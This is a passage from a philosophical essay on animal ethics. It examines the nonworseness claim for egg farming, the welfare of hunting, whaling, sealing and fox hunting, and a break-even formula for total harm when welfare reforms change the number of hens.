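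The puzzle also applies to campaigners and their donors. Horton and Pummer each argue that it is often wrong to give money to a charity that does much less good than another would with the same gift, even when giving nothing would be permissible. On this view, if vegan education did far more for hens than campaigns against cages, a donor who chose the campaigns could be acting wrongly. But it would not follow that she should keep her money. If she will not fund vegan education, she may still fund the campaigns, provided they do some good.

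### A deal that leaves you better off

People who defend sweatshops, factories with very low pay, often make an argument like the farmer's. Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher, stated it as the "nonworseness claim" in his book *Exploitation*, though he rejected the claim himself. The claim is that if I have a right not to deal with you, then a deal that benefits you and that you agree to can't be morally worse than no deal, however unfair it is. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) adds the condition that the deal has no bad effects on third parties.

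The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) recounts John Locke's discussion of a merchant who sells an anchor to the captain of a ship in distress. Anchors normally cost £100, but the merchant charges £5,000 because he knows the captain has to pay. The captain agrees and is better off than he would be without an anchor. If the merchant had no duty to sell him one, then by the nonworseness claim he has done nothing seriously wrong. Locke thought the sale unjust, and most people would probably agree. The captain's complaint is that the merchant took advantage of his danger, and the fact that he would otherwise have sunk does not answer it.

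In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) makes the same point about an employer who pays a worker less than he needs to live on, although she could easily pay more. The worker takes the job because all his other options are worse. Faraci thinks people find the nonworseness claim plausible because they confuse how good a result is with whether someone acted rightly in producing it. The world may be better if the worker has a badly paid job than if he has none, but the employer may still have wronged him, since she could have paid him fairly.

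Outsiders have different options from the employer. If anything they did to improve the worker's pay would make the employer withdraw the job, perhaps they should leave the arrangement alone. Faraci uses the term "Reasonable View" for the position that the employer acts wrongly but outsiders should not stop her. This view depends on the assumption that outsiders can't get her to pay more, which is often false with real employers and laws.

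Benjamin Powell and Matt Zwolinski, who defend sweatshops, also argue that workers can waive any claim to better treatment in order to get the job. Richard points out in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenders also rely on Wertheimer's idea that an exploitative price is one that arises in a defective market. On that view, a low wage may be fair if it is what workers would get in a properly working market. Neither reply helps an egg farmer much, because a hen can't waive a claim or leave for a farmer who offers her more room.

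Even if the nonworseness claim were true for workers, most of its conditions would fail for hens. The farmer has a right not to hatch them, but the hens don't agree to the arrangement. People also take cats to the vet without their agreement, but a good vet acts for the cat's sake. Dropping the agreement condition would mean that nothing is wrong with a forced deal as long as the victim gains from it, and few defenders of sweatshops would accept that for workers.

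It is also doubtful that the hen benefits in the required sense. The worker is better off with the job than without it, but a hen can't be better off for having hatched, as Salt and McMahan both argued. Even if her life is good for her, the farmer's right not to hatch her doesn't give him a right to kill her once she is alive and depends on him.

Egg producers also kill male chicks. If the bargain is supposed to be between the farmer and the hen, these chicks are third parties who die because of it.

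The advice to leave a bad arrangement alone is also weaker for hens. Closing a sweatshop may leave its workers poorer, but when people buy fewer eggs, farmers hatch fewer hens, so there are no displaced hens to be left worse off. The advice makes more sense for hens already on farms. Someone who can't free them can still ask for more room for them while saying that the farmer is wronging them.

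## Hunting, whaling and sealing: less harmful than what?

Nobody breeds wild deer or whales, so hunters can't claim, as farmers can, that the animals owe them their existence. They usually compare the kill with what would otherwise have happened to the animal. A deer shot through the heart and lungs loses consciousness quickly, while a starving deer can take weeks to die, and wolves may begin eating a deer before it is dead. Hunters add that the deer lived far better than a pig on a factory farm.

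All of this can be true, but it leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is not killing the animal. A hunted deer is usually not starving or running from wolves, and it has never lived on a farm. If the hunter doesn't shoot it, it will go on grazing.

### A clean shot and a natural death

The hunter's argument compares a good shot with a bad natural death, but some shots kill slowly or only wound. Bradshaw and Bateson (2000), in *Welfare Implications of Culling Red Deer*, found that 11 per cent of the deer British stalkers shot with rifles needed at least two shots, 7 per cent took between two and fifteen minutes to die, and 2 per cent escaped wounded. Bowhunters lose more of the deer they hit. In *Wounding Rates of White-tailed Deer with Modern Archery Equipment*, Pedersen, Berry and Bossart (2008) reported that bowhunters at a naval base in Maryland hit 908 deer and never found 162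 of them, or 18 per cent. Some of those deer probably recovered, and others must have died slowly.

Hunters can learn to wound fewer animals. A shotgun fires a cloud of pellets, and a bird at the edge of the cloud may fly off with a few in its body. In the early 1990s about a quarter of young pink-footed geese in Denmark were carrying pellets. Danish hunters then began a campaign to shoot from closer range, and the share fell to about 9 per cent, as Noer, Madsen and Hartmann reported in *Reducing Wounding of Game by Shotgun Hunting* (2007).

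Even with these failures, most deer that a competent stalker shoots probably suffer less than deer that starve. Hunters can rightly add that any deer they spare will die eventually, and probably badly, but shooting it also deprives it of the life it would have had until then. Suppose a healthy doe would have lived five more years and then starved to death over three weeks. Shooting her now spares her the three weeks of starvation but takes away the five years. Few owners would make that choice for a dog. The argument is much stronger for an animal that is already starving or badly injured, but hunters usually prefer to shoot healthier ones.

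Some animals that are shot also leave dependent young behind. Australia's national code for commercial kangaroo shooting requires a shooter who kills a female to find and kill her dependent young, but an older joey can hop away and starve or be killed by a predator. Closed seasons reduce the problem for species that give birth at a predictable time of year. A fair estimate of the harm a shot does has to include these deaths.

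The comparison with factory farming depends on what the hunter would otherwise eat. A woman who fills her freezer with venison and stops buying pork may spare several pigs a miserable life. If she buys as much pork as before, killing the deer spares no pigs. If she would have been happy with lentils, hunting should be compared with growing lentils rather than with farming pigs.

### Controlling numbers

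The philosopher Gary Varner separates "therapeutic" hunting, which aims to protect a species or its ecosystem, from hunting for food and hunting for sport. Therapeutic hunting has the strongest case for being compared with starvation, because too many deer can strip a forest of food and then starve.

Suppose 100 deer enter the winter with enough food for 80. Without hunting, 20 starve. If hunters shoot 20 at random in the autumn, the other 80 survive. The same number die, mostly more quickly. But only about four of the 20 shot deer would have starved. The other 16 would have lived, and their deaths leave food for 16 deer that would have starved. Someone who counts only suffering will see this as a clear improvement, but someone who thinks each deer has a right not to be killed can't defend shooting those 16 by pointing to the deer that benefited.

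Tom Regan took the second view and advised people to "let them be" when it came to wild animals. He also doubted that hunting programmes aim to reduce suffering. A manager who wants a steady supply of deer for hunters has reason to keep the herd productive, and over the years more deer may die than if people had left the herd alone.

Which deer people kill shows whether they are trying to control the herd's size. Killing hinds reduces next year's births, but killing a few stags has little effect because one stag can mate with many hinds. A manager who wants to prevent starvation would also consider contraceptive darts, which have worked on some small, isolated herds but are hard to use on thousands of deer in open country. Where darts would work, shooting is not the least harmful way to prevent starvation.

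### Trophies and conservation money

Trophy hunters look for the largest antlers, horns or manes, so they can't easily argue that their victims were about to die anyway. They argue instead that their fees keep other animals alive. In 2014 the Dallas Safari Club, an American hunting group, auctioned a permit to shoot a black rhino in Namibia for $350,000 and promised the money to rhino conservation. The Namibian government issued such permits for old bulls that no longer bred and might injure younger ones.

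There is good evidence for the argument in some places. *Complementary Benefits of Tourism and Hunting to Communal Conservancies in Namibia* (Naidoo et al., 2016) examined 77 areas where local people manage the wildlife and keep the income. In the simulations, a ban on trophy hunting left many fewer of these areas able to cover their running costs. Removing the income from tourism did less damage. If residents turned to cattle after a hunting ban, the land might support fewer wild animals than it does with hunting.

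In other places, hunting has reduced the animal populations whose conservation it was supposed to fund. Packer and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Trophy Hunting on Lion and Leopard Populations in Tanzania*, found that the number of lions killed by hunters fell by half between 1996 and 2008, and fell most steeply where hunters had originally killed the most. They concluded that hunting was probably the main cause of the lions' decline in those areas. Killing one male lion can also lead to several more deaths, because the males that take over his pride usually kill his cubs.

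Critics object more generally that it is the money that protects the animals, and that a donor or a party of photographers could pay for the same land and leave the rhino alive. This objection succeeds only if someone would actually pay. Where tourists will come, trophy hunting should be compared with a reserve without hunting, and it compares badly. In a remote area that few tourists visit, the right comparison may be with a cattle ranch. The funding argument can therefore justify a government in selling permits in some areas, but not trophy hunting as such.

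### The grenade harpoon

Whalers have a harder task than deer stalkers. They shoot from a moving boat at an animal that surfaces briefly to breathe, and they can't get close enough to check whether it is unconscious. A cannon fires a harpoon with a line attached and a grenade containing penthrite, an explosive, which should go off inside the whale. Jónasdóttir, a vet at the Icelandic Food and Veterinary Authority, explains in *Velferð hvala við veiðar á langreyðum á Íslandi 2022* that the shock wave usually knocks the whale out, and the injuries and bleeding keep it from waking. The report covers the 2022 fin whale hunt.

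Observers time each death from the first shot. Under criteria that the International Whaling Commission published in 1980, they treat a whale as dead when its jaw and flippers are slack and it has stopped moving. These criteria can make a hunt look worse than it was, because an unconscious whale may convulse, or better, because a conscious whale may be too weak to struggle.

| Hunt | Whales observed | Died at once | Time to death for the others |
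|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, minke whales, about 2011 | 271 | 82% | Median about 6 minutes |
| Iceland, fin whales, 2014 | 50 | 84% | Median 8 minutes, longest 15 |
| Iceland, fin whales, 2022 | 58 | 59% | Median 11.5 minutes, longest 120 |

The Norwegian median comes from the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission, which whaling and sealing countries set up, and the other figures are in Jónasdóttir's report. Minke whales are much smaller than fin whales, so it is fairer to compare the two Icelandic hunts. The fall from 84 to 59 per cent is too large to attribute to chance, even with such small samples. If the whales that convulsed were already unconscious, the 2022 figure rises only to 67 per cent.

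The whale that took two hours to die had four harpoons in it. The crew had fired six, and darkness made it hard to aim. Another whale, also hit four times, took nearly an hour to die, and two of the grenades fired at it failed to explode. A third escaped with a harpoon in its back after the line broke, and the crew chased it for five hours before engine trouble forced them to turn back. In August an expert from Norway had adjusted the guns and sights of the whaling company, Hvalur, but the share of whales that needed more than one shot only fell from 25 to 24 per cent.

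Eleven of the 92 females that Hvalur killed that year were pregnant, some with foetuses that had reached about two thirds of their birth length, and another was producing milk. Norwegian whalers also kill pregnant females, which Groves (2026) complained about on behalf of the charity Whale and Dolphin Conservation in *More pregnant whales killed by Norway as latest hunt season ends*.

A defender of whaling can argue that even a whale that dies this way fares better than a factory-farmed pig, because it swam free until it was harpooned. But the natural comparison for the killing alone is a slaughterhouse. Under Temple Grandin's guidelines for the American meat industry, a slaughterhouse passes if it stuns about 95 per cent of cattle with the first shot, so one that managed only 59 per cent would fail badly.

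### Iceland's suspension and return

Heimildin's *Authorities confirm a slow and painful death of whales* reports that the Icelandic authority concluded from the 2022 figures that some whales had taken too long to die, judged by the general aims of the animal welfare law. But the authority also concluded that Hvalur had not broken the law's provision on hunting, because the company had used the best methods known in the circumstances.

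These conclusions rest on different baselines. The authority read the provision on hunting as a comparison of Hvalur's methods with other ways of killing whales. A company can always pass that test by using the best method available, however bad it is. The law's general aims allowed the authority to ask whether any way of killing a large whale was good enough.

The authority put that second question to an expert board on animal welfare, which answered on 19 June 2023 that the method did not comply with the law. The fisheries minister, Svandís Svavarsdóttir, then suspended the hunt until the end of August. According to the Ministry of Food, Agriculture and Fisheries' *Hunting of fin whales suspended* (2023), she considered the welfare requirements mandatory and thought whaling had no future if nobody could ensure that whalers met them. In January 2024 the parliamentary ombudsman found that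 the suspension lacked a clear enough legal basis.

The expert board had found it hard to see how whalers could improve their methods. On 28 August, a working group of officials from the veterinary authority and the fisheries directorate disagreed. Three days later, the minister allowed hunting to resume under stricter rules, which the ministry announced in *Stricter conditions and increased supervision a precondition for continuing hunting* (2023).

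Several of the rules address failures from 2022. According to the summary in UNEP's *Regulation No. 895/2023 on fin whale hunting* (2023), whalers must hunt in daylight, aim at a defined part of the body, look for calves before shooting and fire again without delay if the whale survives. In 2022, one whale swam and dived for 19 minutes before the crew fired a second time. The permit conditions on Island.is, the Icelandic government's website, also require gunners to have training in killing methods and whale behaviour. The regulation requires whalers to aim for instant death or, failing that, the shortest killing time possible, and this second option brings back the easier baseline.

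Luke McMillan of Whale and Dolphin Conservation called the new measures "pointless and irrelevant". IFLScience's *Iceland resumes whaling in spite of hopes ban would last forever* quotes him as saying that "there is no humane way to kill whales at sea". His objection is partly a prediction about what training and equipment can achieve. Better figures could disprove that prediction, but would not address the objection that whales should not be killed at all.

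The government issued another whaling licence on 4 December 2024, according to *Fylgirit með skýrslu starfshóps um lagaumgjörð hvalveiða* (2025), an official annex on whaling law. But Hvalur kept its ships in port in 2024 and 2025 because it lacked a market for the meat (Hivert, 2026, *The return of whale hunting in Iceland stirs public debate*), which protected more whales than the new rules could have.

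The company went back to sea in June 2026 and met protests (Agence France-Presse, 2026, *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest*). The first whale it killed that season, on 22 June, took about half an hour to die, and animal protection groups demanded that the company lose its licence (Másson, 2026, *Hvalur háði hálftíma dauðastríð*). The veterinary authority investigated and found no breach of either the welfare law or the new regulation, although the crew had hit the whale with four grenade harpoons over about 31 minutes (Árnason, 2026, *Hálftíma dauðastríð ekki talið brot á lögum um velferð dýra*). The decision shows that a slow death alone does not put a whaler in breach of the rules, but one whale can't show whether the rules have raised the share that die at once.

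The Icelandic whaling company Hvalur ended the season with 93 fin whales out of a quota of 150 (Iceland Review, *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales*, 2026). The government plans to submit a whaling bill in February 2027. It could ban whaling, but in September ministers were still considering other options (AsiaOne, *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated*, 2026). Hvalur's chief executive, Kristján Loftsson, expects the company to survive because earlier bills came to nothing. In *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*, Gronholt-Pedersen (2026) cites a poll in which 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it, and notes that fin whales are plentiful enough in the North Atlantic to sustain a managed hunt. Their numbers address concerns about extinction, but not about how each whale dies.

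### Seals and the World Trade Organization

Canada requires sealers to follow three steps to make sure each seal is dead. The sealer first shoots the seal or strikes it on the top of the skull with a club or a hakapik, a long-handled tool with a hammer head and a spike. He then feels both sides of the skull to check that it is crushed. Finally, he cuts the arteries under the front flippers and lets the seal bleed for at least a minute before skinning it. A sealer may not club a seal more than a year old unless someone has shot it first.

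If sealers carry out all three steps promptly, the seal probably dies as well as most farm animals do. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2007 that sealers could kill seals quickly and without avoidable pain, but did not always do so. Sealers work on moving ice, often in wind and poor light, and a seal shot from a boat may slip into the water before anyone can check its skull.

In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of most seal products, citing the public's moral objections to the hunts. It made exceptions for traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous peoples and for small hunts to manage fish stocks. Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). They argued that the EU could have met its concerns with less damage to trade by allowing products certified and labelled as coming from humanely killed seals.

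The WTO panel accepted that humane killing was possible but doubted that anyone could reliably certify it. Inspectors would have to follow sealers scattered over a vast area of ice and certify how each seal was killed. A strict scheme might be so expensive that few sealers could use it, while a lax one would let in products from seals killed inhumanely. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the finding that certification was not a reasonably available alternative to the ban.

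Canada had also pointed out that Europeans tolerate suffering in their own slaughterhouses and deer hunts. The Appellate Body replied that a WTO member may protect animals to different degrees even where the moral concerns are similar. That settled the point in trade law, but it did not answer Canada's ethical complaint. A European who eats factory-farmed pork and condemns sealing because seals suffer should explain why the pig's suffering counts for less.

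The EU won only in part. The Appellate Body found that the EU had applied the indigenous exception unfairly, partly because Inuit in Greenland could use it much more easily than Inuit in Canada. The EU amended the law in 2015, dropping the exception for managing fish stocks and requiring indigenous hunters to have due regard for animal welfare.

The panel's reasoning was about the difficulty of proving that seals had been killed humanely, though the ruling is often taken as a judgement on whether humane killing is possible. Shoppers face the same difficulty with welfare labels on pork, but those are easier to check because a pig farm stays in one place and an inspector can visit it.

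### Licensing fox hunting or banning it

The dispute over fox hunting in England centred on an explicit comparison between ways of killing foxes. The government asked Lord Burns, a former senior civil servant, to lead an inquiry, which reported in 2000. His committee concluded that being chased, caught and killed by hounds "seriously compromises the welfare of the fox", although most foxes probably lost consciousness within seconds of being caught. It also found that digging out a fox that had gone underground seriously compromised its welfare. Burns later told the House of Lords that the committee had not had enough evidence to call hunting cruel.

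The committee then compared hunting with the alternatives. Farmers would keep killing foxes to protect lambs and poultry even if Parliament banned hunting, and snares and shotguns could also cause serious suffering. The best alternative was lamping, in which a marksman finds a fox at night with a powerful light and shoots it with a rifle. Done properly, lamping was better for the fox than hunting with hounds. But it is unsafe or impractical in some upland areas. The committee thought a ban might leave foxes in those areas worse off unless people could at least use dogs to drive them out of cover towards guns.

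In December 2002 the government introduced a bill that would have written this comparison into law. It would have banned stag hunting and hare coursing outright but let fox hunts apply for registration. Applicants would have had to show that killing foxes in their area would help prevent serious damage, and that no other method was likely to cause significantly less suffering. A hunt in the Welsh hills might have passed, but one in lowland Leicestershire might well have failed because lamping is easier there.

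The House of Commons replaced registration with a ban in 2003. Parliament passed the Hunting Act the following year despite opposition from the House of Lords, and the ban took effect in February 2005. Many supporters of the ban objected to people chasing an animal for pleasure, and would have done so even if snares were found to be worse. People can consistently hold that view and still worry about snares. The ban helps a fox that farmers would leave alone more than it helps one that a farmer now shoots badly.

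Since the ban, many hunts have practised trail hunting, in which hounds follow a scent laid in advance. Hunts describe it as a lawful replacement, while opponents call it a cover for chasing live foxes. Scotland banned trail hunting in 2023, in an Act that also lets people apply for a licence to use more than two dogs in limited circumstances. In England, Labour promised a ban in its 2024 manifesto. The government repeated the promise in its December 2025 animal welfare strategy and planned a consultation for 2026.

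If hounds follow only a laid scent, no fox suffers and the welfare objection no longer applies. The case for banning trail hunting therefore depends on how often hounds chase foxes, and on whether the police can tell accidental chases from deliberate ones.

### Oregon's petition

Campaigners in Oregon proposed a much stricter baseline. Like most American states, Oregon exempts hunting, fishing and ordinary farming from its laws against animal abuse. Initiative Petition 28 would have removed those exemptions, so the law would have treated shooting a healthy deer much as it treats shooting a neighbour's dog. A hunter could not have defended himself by showing that he had used a better rifle than other hunters, or that winter might have killed the deer.

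Organisers needed 117,173 valid signatures to put the measure on the November 2026 ballot. Oregon rejected the petition after officials validated only a fraction of the signatures, according to ForceChange's *Demand Accountability For Alleged Disregard Of Animal Welfare* (2026), an appeal on a campaign website that backed the measure.

A hunter who accepted the petition's baseline could defend shooting a dying deer, but hardly any other. Under the test in the 2002 fox-hunting bill, he could defend killing a healthy animal if it threatened serious damage and he used the least painful method. A humane standard can therefore protect a practice, as Iceland's "best known methods" standard protected Hvalur, or rule it out, as the expert board's stricter standard briefly did.

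## Counting total harm when a reform changes the number of animals

Iceland uses a quota to limit how many whales Hvalur kills and a separate regulation to control how it kills them. On egg farms, the number of animals is harder to separate from their treatment, because farmers may need more hens in barns than in cages to supply the same number of eggs. A reform that improves each hen's life could therefore still increase total suffering.

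Drug policy raises the same problem. In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), the American psychologist Robert MacCoun discussed how a government can discourage people from using drugs, persuade users to take less, or make each use less harmful, for instance by giving out clean needles. He distinguished lowering the harm of each use from lowering total harm. If clean needles led enough people to start injecting, total harm could rise even though each injection was safer. Opponents of egg farming can similarly ask people to give up eggs, eat fewer, or buy eggs from hens kept in barns.

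In *Harm Reduction*, the psychologist Alan Marlatt quotes a public health working group that defined the total harm from drugs as total use times the average harm per unit of use. The research group Rethink Priorities describes the same calculation for animals, measuring harm as time in pain.

### The break-even point

Let N be the number of victims and h the average harm to each. Total harm is then

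H = N × h

Suppose a reform cuts h by a fraction r, so that each victim suffers (1 − r)h, and changes the number of victims from N to M. Total harm falls if

M × (1 − r)h < N × h, which is the same as M/N < 1/(1 − r)

The reform therefore lowers total harm unless the number of victims grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r) or more.

If a hypothetical reform cut each hen's suffering by 30 per cent but required 7 per cent more hens, total harm would fall by about a quarter, to 1.07 × 0.70 = 0.749 of its previous level. Farmers would need about 43 per cent more hens to cancel the benefit (1/0.70 ≈ 1.43). A trivial reform that cut each hen's suffering by only 5 per cent would leave total harm slightly higher than before if it also required 7 per cent more hens.

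N can also count all the hens that farmers will ever keep, so that the total includes the effect of entrenchment. In the invented example used earlier to test durability, a cage ban made farms operate for 1.95 times as long in total. If a barn hen suffers 6 units of harm and a caged hen suffers 10, the break-even factor is 1.67, so the ban increases total harm. This assumes that farms are the same size with or without the ban and that, without it, nobody else would have supplied the eggs after the farms closed.

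Total harm also depends on how long each animal lives. A chicken that lives for 56 days instead of 42 has a third more days in which to suffer, so its daily suffering has to fall by more than 25 per cent (42/56 = 0.75) before its lifetime suffering falls. A farm that sells the same number of these birds each year will also have a third more of them alive at any time, but only because each one lives longer. To avoid counting the extra days twice, we can multiply the number of birds slaughtered by their lifetime suffering, or the number alive at any time by their daily suffering.

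"More hens" can mean more hens alive at one time or more hens hatched and killed. Many American egg farmers temporarily cut their hens' feed and light so that the hens stop laying and later start again. According to PETA, this can keep a hen in production until she is 110 weeks old or more, instead of about 80. *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso, 2021) reports that farmers do this to between 60 and 80 per cent of caged hens but to fewer than 15 per cent of cage-free hens.

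Suppose that hens start laying at 20 weeks and lay equally well in cages and barns, and that farmers kill caged hens at 110 weeks and barn hens at 80. Two caged hens then lay for a total of 180 weeks, as do three barn hens. To produce as many eggs, the barn farmer needs no more hens in the shed on a given day, but he sends 50 per cent more to slaughter, and hatcheries kill 50 per cent more male chicks to supply him. Whether someone thinks the number of hens has risen therefore depends on whether they care about killing or only about suffering in the shed.

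### Hours of pain

The most detailed estimates of h for hens come from the Welfare Footprint Project, a research group that measures animal suffering in hours. Its researchers estimated how long each serious problem hurts a hen, how badly, and what share of hens it affects. If a condition causes ten hours of pain and affects 70 per cent of hens, the average is seven hours per hen. The researchers included broken keel bones (breastbones), pecking injuries, egg peritonitis (an abdominal infection) and the journey to slaughter. They also counted psychological distress, such as the frustration of a hen who has nowhere to nest, as pain.

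The researchers sorted pain into four levels. A hen can ignore annoying pain most of the time. Hurtful pain stays in her awareness and makes her forage less. Disabling pain prevents all enjoyment, and excruciating pain is intolerable even for a few seconds.

The table compares a hen in a battery cage with a hen in an aviary, which is a barn with litter on the floor and raised perches and nests. The hours are from *Welfare Footprint Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The percentages and the figure for excruciating pain are from *Improving hen welfare*, a personal website. The last column applies the break-even formula to each level.

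| Level of pain | Reduction for each hen | Increase in hens that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 4,645 hours (69%) | 223% |
| Hurtful | 2,313 hours (57%) | 133% |
| Disabling | 275 hours (64%) | 178% |
| Excruciating | 36 seconds (20%) | 25% |

If these estimates are roughly right, farmers would have to more than double the number of hens before barns caused more hurtful or disabling pain than battery cages. The reduction in excruciating pain is too small to distinguish from zero.

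Noble Foods, however, was giving up colony cages, which researchers call furnished cages, and the gain from leaving those is smaller. The same forum post estimates that moving a hen from a furnished cage to an aviary spares her 1,410 hours of hurtful pain and 4,065 hours of annoying pain, and it lists no saving of disabling pain. The percentages in the table imply about 3,160 hours of hurtful pain for a hen in a furnished cage and about 1,750 for a hen in an aviary, a reduction of 45 per cent. Total hurtful pain would be unchanged if the number of hens rose by about 80 per cent.

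The increase in hens seems to be far smaller. In *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production*, Martinic, Magrin and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if British farmers changed their housing but produced the same number of eggs. Moving all caged production into barns would increase the national flock of 40.44 million by 0.74 per cent, or about 300,000 hens, according to Agriland's *Don't count your chickens before egg emissions are calculated*. Moving it to free-range farms would increase the flock by 1.01 per cent. Cages supplied a little over a quarter of the eggs, so the farmers who gave them up would need roughly 3 or 4 per cent more hens.

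Beyond Cage Free's open letter is therefore right that cage-free farms need more hens to produce the same number of eggs, but an increase of this size could cancel only a very small improvement per hen. The increase would matter if leaving a furnished cage doesn't reduce a hen's disabling pain, because 3 per cent more hens would then mean about 3 per cent more disabling pain in total. A person who cares only about severe pain could accept all these figures and see no reason to prefer barns to furnished cages.

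Chickens kept for meat are a simpler case, because the estimates mostly point the same way. *Improving hen welfare* gives figures for the European Chicken Commitment, a set of standards that includes slower-growing breeds. Over its life, a bird kept to these standards has 32 fewer hours of disabling pain and 78 fewer of hurtful pain, but 15 more of annoying pain. Even if an hour of annoying pain counted as much as an hour of disabling pain, the bird would have about 14 per cent less total pain, and farmers could raise about 16 per cent more birds before total harm rose. Counting worse pain more heavily strengthens the case. ScienceBlog's *Preventing Hours of Pain in Chickens* reports that a later study of the same standards estimated a reduction of 15 to 100 hours of intense pain per bird, for an extra dollar per kilogram of meat.

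### PETA's objections

In a white paper, PETA calls the Welfare Footprint estimates "deeply flawed". It describes barns where 85 to 97 per cent of hens break their keel bones, hens miss 9 to 21 per cent of their landings, and each bird has 1 to 1.5 square feet of floor. Researchers cited in the paper estimate that feather pecking occurs in at least 80 per cent of American cage-free flocks.

These figures show that barns are bad places for hens, but not how barns compare with cages. To compare them, we would also need to know how many caged hens break their keels, and how much being unable to walk, perch or nest matters to a hen. PETA accepts that barns improve some things and make others worse. To conclude that the overall gain is minimal, it needs a way to weigh the improvements against the new problems, but the white paper doesn't offer one.

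PETA has a better point about what the estimates leave out. The main analysis covers only the laying phase, so it ignores the hen's first 16 to 20 weeks, breeding hens and male chicks. Including them may not change the number of hours that a barn saves each hen, because hatcheries treat chicks in much the same way whether they are going to cages or barns. But it would change the percentage reduction in harm, and so the number of extra hens that would cancel the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hen suffers 100 units in a cage and 40 in a barn, a reduction of 60 per cent. Farmers could then keep up to 150 per cent more hens before total harm rose. If hatching, rearing and the death of a male chick add another 50 units in both systems, the totals are 150 and 90. The reduction is then 40 per cent, and farmers could keep only about 67 per cent more hens before total harm rose.

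Other omitted problems may be worse in barns, so counting them could reduce the hours saved. PETA mentions ammonia, sore feet, fires, and the mass killing of flocks infected with bird flu, which farmers often carry out by shutting off the ventilation until the birds die of heat. PETA's own numbers give little support to the idea that mass killing is a bigger problem in barns. In the first ten months of 2025, cage-free hens were about 45 per cent of American laying hens but 40 per cent of the 41 million killed because of bird flu.

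The Welfare Footprint researchers also made choices that count against barns, and they describe their estimates of the benefit as a minimum. Anyone can change the assumptions on their website and see new results. Critics have questioned some of the inputs, including the peritonitis figures, which came from two American studies that found no statistically significant difference between systems. The Welfare Footprint Project's forthcoming book, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, will cover the whole process from hatchery to slaughter, including breeding hens and male chicks. It will also estimate suffering per egg, which accounts for any difference in the number of hens.

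### Whether more hens die in barns

Early deaths raise both parts of the formula. A hen that dies early has usually suffered first, which raises h, and the farmer needs another hen to lay the eggs she would have laid, which raises N. Weeks, Lambton and Williams (*Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability of the Variation in Reported Levels*, 2016) combined data on 3,851 flocks and found that more hens died in loose housing than in cages. Most of their data came from free-range farms, where on average 10 per cent of hens had died by 60 to 80 weeks of age. The worst flock lost 69 per cent of its hens.

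Schuck-Paim and her two co-authors studied cages and indoor barns, but not free-range farms. They gathered records of 6,040 commercial flocks in 16 countries, with 176 million hens in total, and adjusted them to show the share of hens that had died by 60 weeks. In barns, this share fell by 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year after 2000, while in battery cages it hardly changed. In the most recent data, between 3 and 5 per cent of hens died in each type of housing, with no significant difference between types. The researchers think that farmers had to learn how to run barns, as they had once done with cages. In Norway, mortality in one type of barn fell from 10.3 per cent in 2003 to 3.3 per cent in 2010.

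The study has limits, which its authors discuss. Nearly all the data came from Europe and North America. Farmers may also miss some of the dead birds in a large barn, which would make barns look safer than they are. All three authors are now listed as members of the Welfare Footprint Institute, so the mortality study and the pain estimates are not independent of each other.

Martinic and colleagues reached a less favourable result for cage-free farms in 2026, but they used data from 2009 and 2010. They assumed that 7 per cent of free-range hens and 2.5 per cent of hens in furnished cages would die, according to PoultryMed's *Why Organic and Free-Range Production Can Harm the Environment?* (2026). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to environmental impact of welfare-driven policy changes*, Ilias Kyriazakis, whose team collected the data, called the study methodologically flawed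 for using them to represent farms in 2023. Christine Nicol, a professor of animal welfare, cited the study by Schuck-Paim and colleagues to say that deaths in indoor barns now match those in cages, but added that free-range farms vary more. In the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *100% organic free-range egg production could have negative consequences* (2026), Martinic and colleagues defend the data as the most comprehensive available for Britain.

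Newer British data could settle much of this, but not how much hens suffer, because a system can keep sick animals alive. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that a weak hen in a cage can eat and drink without moving, so she may survive for weeks in a state that would kill her in a barn. Stoddard (2026) reports in *Organic free-range eggs are not all they’re cracked up to be* that Martinic and colleagues had only three welfare indicators and warn readers to interpret them "with caution".

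### Counting hens or counting harm

Beyond Cage Free addressed its letter to the AI industry and to effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good. The letter quotes Lewis Bollard, who writes a newsletter for the funder Coefficient Giving. In *The AI Windfall* (2026), Bollard reported that new AI millionaires had already given tens of millions of dollars that year to help factory-farmed animals.

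The letter asks these donors to judge success by the number of animals, which means tracking N and ignoring h. By that measure, a campaign that moved 100 hens from furnished cages to barns would be a small failure, because it would add about three hens. But using the estimates above for hurtful pain, and ignoring the extra hens, the campaign would reduce total harm by as much as having 45 fewer hens in furnished cages. A donor who tracks total harm should then prefer plant-based campaigns if the same money spent on them would mean at least 45 fewer hens. Whether it would is a question of fact, and the letter's signatories could turn out to be right about it while still taking h into account.

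In Defense of Animals' *World Vegan Month & the Beyond Cage-Free Movement for Animal Liberation* (2026) warns that cage-free labels encourage people to keep buying eggs. If they do, N would rise by more than the 3 or 4 per cent in the British model. But cancelling the estimated reduction in hurtful pain would require about 80 per cent more hens, counted over all future years, than farmers would have kept in furnished cages.

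### What the formula leaves out

The formula lets relief for one hen make up for harm to another. If every hen has a right not to be property, as Francione believes, then a reform that leads farmers to breed 70 more hens adds 70 violations, and greater comfort for the other 1,000 does not offset them. Leaving rights out therefore favours reformers. Some people would instead include killing in the sum. In the example with 30 per cent less suffering and 7 per cent more hens, suppose that each caged hen suffers 10 units over her life and that killing her adds k units of harm. The reform lowers total harm if 1.07 × (7 + k) is less than 10 + k, which is true as long as k is below about 36. The extra deaths would therefore outweigh the relief only for someone who thinks killing a hen is more than three and a half times as bad as everything she suffers in a cage.

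The formula also counts only harm, so it always ranks an empty shed above a full one. This favours abolitionists over defenders of the humane-use view, who want to count the good in a contented hen's life as well.

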